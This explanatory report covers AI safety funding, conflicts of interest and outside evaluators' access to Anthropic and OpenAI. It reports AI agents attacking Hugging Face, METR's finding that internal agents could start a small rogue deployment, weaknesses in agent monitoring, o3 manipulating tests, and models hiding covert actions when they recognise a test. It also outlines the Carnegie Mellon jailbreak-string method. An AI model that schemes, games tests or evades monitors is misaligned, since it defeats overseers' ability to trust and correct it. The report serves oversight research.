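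Tobacco is a more extreme case. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of whether other people's smoke is harmful. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that it wasn't, compared with 13% of the rest. The companies may have changed these authors' minds or found people who already agreed with them. The result for the public was much the same either way, so the choice of recipient deserves as much attention as the terms of the contract. The comparison with AI is limited, because tobacco companies wanted people to doubt a harm that was already killing their customers, whereas several AI developers say openly that their technology could be catastrophic.

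In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) directly compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Of the AI professors in the computer science departments at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley whose funding they could establish, more than half had received money from large technology companies. If that is typical, a journal or government that wants an expert with no such ties has far fewer people to choose from. But the study did not test whether the money affected anyone's findings. It also covered technology companies in general, and most of the money had nothing to do with AI safety.

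Nobody appears to have made a comparison like Cochrane's for AI safety. It would need many tests of similar models, some paid for by the developer and some not, but independent tests of closed models are scarce because the developer controls access.

### Donors with shares and evaluators with free tokens

A researcher who takes no company money can still depend on the AI industry through a donor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Schmidt's foundation and Tallinn later became philanthropic donors to the AI Safety Fund. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving. All of them were giving to AI safety before Anthropic was worth much, so it would be unfair to treat their donations as a way of protecting an investment, but their money is still connected with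 the companies.

The financial connection between AI developers and outside safety research may soon become much closer. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan couldn't verify this projection, which covers giving to every cause. Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood Research shows what such money can do for safety. Redwood was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on how much those companies are worth.

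A single critical report is unlikely to lower an AI company's share price enough for a donor to notice, so donors who hold shares probably wouldn't suppress one to protect their investment. The greater risk is that funding for all their grantees could fall at once. If a serious accident halved the value of AI companies, these donors would have much less to give, just when governments and the public most needed outside investigators. Donors could avoid this by selling their shares early and investing in something else, though they would give up any later gains.

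Evaluators can also depend on developers without taking their money. METR accepts no payment for assessing the risks of frontier models, but it does accept access and free tokens from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Refusing payment removes one reason to please a developer, since METR's salaries don't depend on the next contract. But its work would still suffer if a developer withdrew the tokens or access.

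METR lists 19 of its 22 risk assessments as partnerships with a company, which shows how much it relies on cooperation. The three done without company involvement were all of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download. METR states whether a company was involved in each assessment, which helps readers judge them. It would help more if METR also published the value of the free tokens, so that readers could compare it with a normal fee.

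### What the safeguards leave open

The Alignment Project has the strongest safeguards of the five programmes. OpenAI says its grant doesn't influence selection and only pays for more of the projects that reviewers have already approved. The institute's staff who help applicants improve a proposal can't sit on the panel that assesses it. Recipients own what they produce but must let the project use it for free. The fund has 16 partners, so no single company could close it by leaving.

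The published rules leave funders some leeway. UK AISI says some funders may also score applications by their own methods. The government's standard contract covers only the projects the government pays for, and DSIT warns that recipients funded by partners may sign agreements with different terms. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which contract applies to its share of the funding.

Some of the fund's advisers have ties to its funders or grant recipients. Its advisory board includes Bengio, whose nonprofit received a grant, a scientist from Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, who has been a director of OpenAI since 2024. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and nothing suggests that any of the three influenced a decision that concerned them. In a field this small, a board with no such ties would probably lack some of the best judges. Publishing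 which members stepped aside from which decisions would resolve most of the doubt.

A public body also has its own interests. Under its standard contract, the British government can change a project's scope, cut its grant or end it with 30 working days' notice. It can also stop paying if one of the recipient's employees brings the department into disrepute. That clause is presumably meant for misconduct, but a researcher whose findings embarrassed a minister might worry about it. The institute also needs developers to let it test their models before release. Anthropic, which withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, also provides grant money that the institute distributes.

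More public money would reduce the dependence on companies. The package that included the biosecurity laboratory also has £120 million for the institute, more than 20 times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project. Without a permanent public body, a fund can lose its independent manager, as the AI Safety Fund did. The Meridian Institute, which ran the fund at first, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund's main safeguard had been that the companies paid and someone else decided how to spend the money. Those companies founded the Forum, which plans to spend what is left on narrowly defined projects.

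Developers could remove some of these doubts cheaply. They could commit money for several years at a time, so that an unwelcome paper wouldn't put next year's salaries at risk, and let whoever runs the fund publish the contracts. They could also ask for a short public report on every grant, even when the research found nothing. OpenAI could still do this for the $10 million it offered in 2023.

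## What happened when outside evaluators were let inside

In 2023 outside evaluators could at best test a frontier model for a short time before its release. By November 2026 six of them had laptops and office space at Anthropic, and another team of six had arranged to spend four months at OpenAI. Developers agreed to most of this access in the months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so little is known yet about how it works in practice.

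### Testing before release

METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, published its first results, on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, in March 2023. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of unfinished models since the launch of GPT-4. But the next assessment listed in METR's *Featured Research* is from August 2024, when METR reported on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released three months earlier.

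Access became more regular during 2024. The British government's AI Safety Institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 before its public release and published its own paper alongside OpenAI's account of the model (Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024)).

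Evaluators also need time. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, METR said it had had relatively little time to test them, less than for o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR thought the models would have scored higher if it had worked on them for longer. A rushed test tends to underestimate a dangerous ability, because the evaluator reports only what the model managed in the time available. METR still found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety, and later told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the versions it was considering for launch. Both accounts may be true, since evaluators can receive the right versions of a model without getting enough time to test them.

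METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before release was the wrong basis for managing the risk, however well evaluators did it. A model can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, and testing the model provides little evidence of whether the company would notice. METR therefore started to examine the companies as well. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

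### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, applied this approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models and to the reasoning these models write out before they answer. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was going.

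METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

The main question was whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but couldn't have sustained it against strong countermeasures. It expected agents to become considerably better at this within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

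METR openly described its concessions to the companies. Any company could withdraw unannounced until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected these choices. One reader commented below the report that evaluators depend more on the relationship than companies depend on the evaluation.

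METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the concessions suggests that those conclusions are wrong. But a finding about four companies together puts little pressure on any one of them. An employee or a regulator would not learn from METR's report which company had the weakest controls.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let METR in again. The team consisted of two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned for the team to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The team had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

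METR's report of August 2026 still had a large effect. A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, read the report and resigned days later with a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the idea of slowing down. Six days of limited access drew more public attention than three years of pre-release tests, though an attack on a real company would have drawn more attention than a test result in any case.

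During the same summer, from 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI tried a closer arrangement. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them stayed in the building. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a private 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose what it removed. Both groups said they expected more openness in future.

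### Anthropic's pledge and METR's six staff

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for developers to slow down. He proposed, among other things, that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to doing this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do this too and give evaluators "employee-like access". That phrase left a lot to negotiate, because employees of these companies can't see everything either. No law at the time required either company to let evaluators in.

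The hardest negotiations were over publication. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later gave way on some of this. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, gives the main terms:

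- METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, the internal design of Anthropic's models.
- Anthropic cannot veto what METR concludes about its risks, incidents and practices.
- Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR can say publicly that it disagrees, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed.

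Anthropic also encouraged its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Such conversations may be as useful as access to the computer systems, because an outsider often doesn't know which document to ask for until somebody mentions it.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access, which is the highest of three tiers Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, the nonprofit that wrote the virology test for the AI Safety Fund, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic described its work with Faculty, a British AI company owned by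 Accenture, as early-stage, and was still talking to Hugging Face. Anthropic has therefore kept its promise with one organisation and partly kept it with a second.

Six people may well be too few. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get bigger teams and rotating staff. He expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank inspectors also work for the state, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

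### What METR learned at Anthropic, and what readers could check

METR's most important report on Anthropic so far came from an earlier agreement. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before Amodei's pledge and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic supplied data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

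METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because its access let it include unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

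Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, and METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

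His second reason is serious. Explaining in detail how AI speeds up AI research could do real harm, and a university researcher with the same findings would have to consider that risk too. But the reason also suits a company that wants to keep its methods from rivals, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence could check METR's judgement without making anything public.

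### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and its relations with outside evaluators became a public dispute. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. On 8 October the three published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models are thinking.

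OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also spoke of a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, and said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI did not identify the information in its full statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

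The researchers deny sharing any confidential information outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem.

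According to the Journal, the investigation began with a leak. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI started looking for the source and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to see their messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats were set to delete themselves. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

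Greenblatt's position helps explain why the two accounts differ so much. He was a METR contractor on the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak had to talk to him. He was also campaigning for companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. Balesni was promoting a similar proposal inside OpenAI, and said he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the version he sent. A manager could see their contact with Greenblatt as an unapproved channel to a campaigner, while Balesni and Korbak saw it as ordinary cooperation with a safety expert.

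Nothing published settles who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't disclose without revealing the secrets it was protecting. The researchers can't answer an accusation whose details they say they never received. Either way, the dismissals probably made evaluators' work harder. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, but some people at OpenAI very likely did become more careful after seeing METR's main contact lose his job. He wants companies to write clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators, which would protect both company secrets and employees.

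Anthropic has such a rule, but it excludes model architecture, the main subject of the dispute at OpenAI. If Anthropic were developing a design that hid more of a model's reasoning, METR's staff might have to infer this from the model's behaviour.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the research lab Transluce. Korbak and Balesni had both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quote the main terms.

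| Assessor | What it will study | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help OpenAI find and fix faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not defined in detail | Findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
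| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of that model, records of its behaviour and the alerts from monitoring it | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and staff that OpenAI has approved in advance | Findings, after redactions |

OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring. The company doesn't appear to have announced how long METR, Goodfire or Transluce will stay. It calls these agreements a first phase, with longer arrangements to follow.

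Apollo has published the most about its terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also refuse to supply information on grounds of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property.

The rules on talking to staff are stricter. Suppose an engineer knows that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If she is on OpenAI's list of approved contacts, she can tell Apollo, but Apollo can't publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, for example from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. If the engineer isn't on the list and approaches Apollo herself, Apollo has to involve OpenAI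 before any substantive conversation with her. After the events of October, she might keep quiet.

Requiring confirmation is defensible, since staff can be mistaken and an evaluator shouldn't publish rumours. But a newspaper would normally check such a claim with a second source without asking the company for permission to talk to that source.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow remits and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two seemed able to talk to employees, she said, which she thought important because employees point out what an evaluator has missed. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Both comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it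 won't be enough* (2026).

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. It also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fell short of the pledge. He noticed that OpenAI had linked them to the White House accord of September, in which six companies agreed to independent assessments, and hadn't mentioned Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That description is fair because the results go mainly to OpenAI, although The Information reported that Goodfire had turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it.

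OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

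OpenAI gives its assessors considerably deeper access than METR had to o3 in 2025, and its promise not to remove findings for being unfavourable improves on the summer's trial. But Anthropic gave METR more access a month earlier. At Anthropic, METR can see what the risk teams see, apart from a few listed exceptions, while OpenAI's assessors see what OpenAI has agreed to show them. Anthropic's terms make it much easier for an evaluator to find an unexpected problem. METR's assessment of the training run OpenAI selected would not reveal anything important that happened outside that run.

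### Why there are no universities among them

None of OpenAI's four assessors is a university, nor are any of the evaluators Anthropic has named (METR, SecureBio and Faculty). Both companies choose their own evaluators, and can keep doing so until laws such as the one in Illinois require audits. An academic who wants to do this work therefore has no obvious place to apply.

The work also suits a specialised nonprofit better than a university department. Evaluators have to work full-time for weeks or months, often at the company, on evidence they may never be able to publish. A doctoral student could lose a thesis chapter to a single redaction. METR, which takes no payment for these assessments, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than 100 times the average Alignment Project grant. Few academic groups could afford to station six people inside a company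 for free.

Anthropic's conditions could exclude some academics who do have the time. The company wants evaluators to be independent, for example by not owning its shares or receiving funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. A professor who pays students from an Anthropic grant might therefore not qualify. If so, a company that funds many university groups would reduce the number of academics who could later inspect it.

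Academics can still take part as individuals. METR hired Greenblatt on contract for the Hugging Face investigation while he worked elsewhere, and could presumably hire a professor who knows statistics or computer security in the same way, though OpenAI would probably have to approve the choice. Academics can also examine evaluators' published methods. This would be useful now that METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, because a mistake in its approach could affect what the public believes about two of the leading developers.

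Researchers without inside access can't repeat the assessments. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. A careful academic working from public data in autumn 2026 could therefore have reached a different conclusion from METR's without making a mistake.

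## Whether outside results reach the developers' models

Most outside researchers never work at a developer and can influence it only through what they publish. A published method for making models more honest makes a product more honest only if someone trains the product's model with it, and for a leading closed model only the developer can do that. Outside findings can also influence regulators or customers, but this lowers the risk only if the developer then changes something.

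### From a paper to a product

An outside result usually has to get through five steps before it affects a model that people use.

1. Someone at the developer notices it among the thousands of AI papers that appear each year.
2. The developer's staff reproduce it. They may fail because the paper left out a detail, or because the original effect was partly luck.
3. They test it on a much larger model, which takes computing power that other teams also want. An effect found in a small model may disappear.
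4. They work out what it costs. A method that makes a model slower, worse at programming or more likely to refuse harmless requests makes the product harder to sell.
5. They build it into the training or monitoring of a real product, and check that it still works in each new version.

A sound result can fail to get past any of these steps, and the researcher may never learn which one. Outsiders can make the first two easier by publishing working code. The remaining steps depend on models, computing power and product decisions that the developer controls.

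### A training method that spread quickly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Stanford University, went from paper to product in little more than a year. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people choose the better of two answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. The main model then writes new answers and learns to produce the kind that the reward model scores highly. The process takes a lot of computing power and is often unstable.

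DPO uses the main model itself to predict people's choices. Suppose training has made answer A a times as likely as it was at the start, and answer B b times as likely. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then

a^β / (a^β + b^β)

If β is 1, and training has doubled the chance of A and halved the chance of B, the prediction is 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%. Training adjusts the model so that these predictions fit the choices people made. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. The developer doesn't need a reward model, and the main model doesn't have to write new answers during training.

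Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to six billion parameters. It controlled the sentiment of a text better than reinforcement learning, the usual method, and was at least as good at summaries and simple dialogue. Meta then used DPO for Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba both found DPO cheaper and more stable than reinforcement learning, and better at teaching models to follow instructions and behave safely. Meta also changed DPO's calculation to make it more stable.

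Safety was therefore one of DPO's benefits, but the method would probably have spread without that benefit. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes using DPO to improve the model's programming and its ability to follow instructions about tone, length and format. Much of DPO's appeal was that it didn't need a reward model, but Meta kept one to pick the best of 10 to 30 candidate answers for other training data.

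OpenAI (2024) offered DPO to customers for tasks where "tone, style, and creativity matter". Its example was a financial analysts' assistant that became more accurate, going from 75% to over 80%. Microsoft advertised DPO in similar terms. Neither company presented it as a safety measure. Selling it to customers also doesn't show that OpenAI used it on its own main models. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training for Singaporean English, still described DPO's role in safety training as underexplored.

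DPO can make a model safer or more dangerous, depending on which answers the developer marks as better. The model learns to refuse requests for a poison recipe if people prefer the refusal, and it learns to flatter if they prefer flattery. Stanford's work made it cheaper to train models on preferences, but Meta and Alibaba still had to choose the preferences for their own models.

Outsiders will soon lose one way of studying such training on a closed model. According to OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, the company is closing its fine-tuning platform. New users can no longer join, and eligible existing customers can start training until 6 January 2027.

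### A flaw that developers could only partly fix

University researchers can also find a fault and leave the developer to fix it. In July 2023 a team led from Carnegie Mellon University published an automated method for finding strings of characters that make a chatbot comply with a harmful request. The researchers developed the strings on open-weight models, because the search needs access to a model's internal calculations. Some of the strings also worked on closed chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

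The team told the companies before publishing, and the companies blocked the specific strings in the paper, but the team could easily generate more. The finding reached the developers quickly because it was embarrassing, simple to reproduce and about their own products. A general fix was much harder. Some developers have since put classifiers around their models, like those around Fable 5. It is hard to say how much the Carnegie Mellon work contributed to this, since many other people were finding ways around safeguards at the time.

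People can carry a finding into a company too. Zico Kolter, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, joined OpenAI's board the following year.

### Training models not to deceive

Apollo Research avoided some of the usual obstacles by working with OpenAI from the start. In September 2025 the two organisations reported an attempt to train models not to scheme, that is, not to pretend to share people's aims while secretly pursuing others. They measured a simpler behaviour, "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

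OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of written rules before acting. The rules forbade covert actions and required the models to report violations and refuse any task they couldn't do honestly. The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 situations, which other researchers had built separately to differ from the training.

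Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction. Deception fell much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%, on an internal OpenAI test that resembles ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI measured this differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. It did not fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

One possible reason is that the models often recognised that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and decreased when they added them. The training also made the models recognise tests more often, so some of the improvement may appear only when the models think they are being tested.

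The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports two further problems. The researchers gave one model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". The new training suppressed the goal, but carefully written prompts brought it back. In another experiment, further training for performance alone made a model more deceptive again. A developer that adopts such a method therefore can't apply it once and then continue ordinary training.

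OpenAI did most of the training, while Apollo led the tests and analysis and built some of the training situations. For the length of the project, OpenAI let Apollo read a limited amount of the models' reasoning, which is hidden from ordinary users. A university group with only API access could not have done the same study.

OpenAI did not say it had released the models trained this way. It described other steps to make GPT-5 less deceptive, such as training it to admit when a task is impossible. Apollo Research's tests, by contrast, clearly reached the developers. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 system cards (the reports developers publish about new models) with results from its tests between August 2024 and July 2026. Twelve were from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Meta.

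A test is easier to adopt than a training method because the developer can run it on a nearly finished model without changing the product. But the developer doesn't have to act on the result. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model anyway. In July Apollo reported that the reinforcement learning developers use for their products makes models more inclined to do whatever they think will earn a reward. Fixing this could require developers to change the training that makes their models capable, a much bigger change than adding another test. OpenAI already knew Apollo's work well when it chose the group as one of its four assessors later that year.

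### Whether developers adopt the safety work that also pays

DPO's success fits the suspicion that developers adopt safety work mainly when it also improves their products. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study of safety benchmarks by Richard Ren and colleagues, allows a rough test, since developers have commercial reasons to improve any safety score that rises with capability.

The researchers gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score captured the main way the models differed, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in their results. The researchers then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed. They counted anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had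 an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting attacks of the Carnegie Mellon type | GCG | −0.28 |
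| Not repeating a user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with the models' capability. More capable models knew more about ethics and gave answers that people preferred, but they were also more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

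The topics of developers' own papers partly fit the suspicion that developers favor safety research that pays. In Delaney and colleagues' count, the largest topic was human feedback, where scores on the usual benchmarks rise closely with capability. One of the smallest was removing dangerous knowledge, where more capable models do worse. But robustness also ranked high, although more capable models weren't more resistant to newer attacks. Developers had other reasons to work on robustness, such as their reputation. The claim therefore holds up only if "pays" includes avoiding scandal and satisfying regulators, and that broader definition makes it much less predictive.

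*Safetywashing* also shows how a developer can adopt an outside benchmark and misuse it. BBQ, a test of social bias, uses questions that lack the information needed to answer them, to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. For comparison, it also includes versions with that information. Scores on these easier versions closely follow capability, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result. Outside researchers also have a reason to exaggerate, because presenting capability research as safety research can help them win grants.

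The correlations can't show why a safety score rises with capability. A company that can afford to train a large model can probably also afford more safety training, so both scores might rise even if separate work produced the safety. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may since have reduced sycophancy, for example. A safety problem can also be important even if capability research happens to be fixing it. Outsiders might still do better to leave such problems to the companies, as Ren and colleagues suggest, and work on those that get worse as models improve.

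### AI agents and 28 human researchers

Developers may soon need fewer outside ideas for problems they can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Chen was in Anthropic's fellowship, Wen was at Berkeley and Kirchner worked for Anthropic.

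Four agents surveyed the published research on a fault. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing methods on a model with between two and seven billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents could see each other's results. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmark questions, and the system rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. A method's score was the share of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour that it closed. A method had to improve every benchmark for a fault, or it scored zero.

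The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on larger models. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research proposed 30 methods covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each. For each of the seven faults, the best agent method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours.

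Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted one idea and could not revise it after seeing the result. The agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck helped it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on general abilities, and a researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem with a small change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at frontier companies might have done better. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

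More surprisingly, 30 runs that began with a researcher's proposal did only about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents in both groups had read the same published research, so this doesn't show that they could have managed without people's work.

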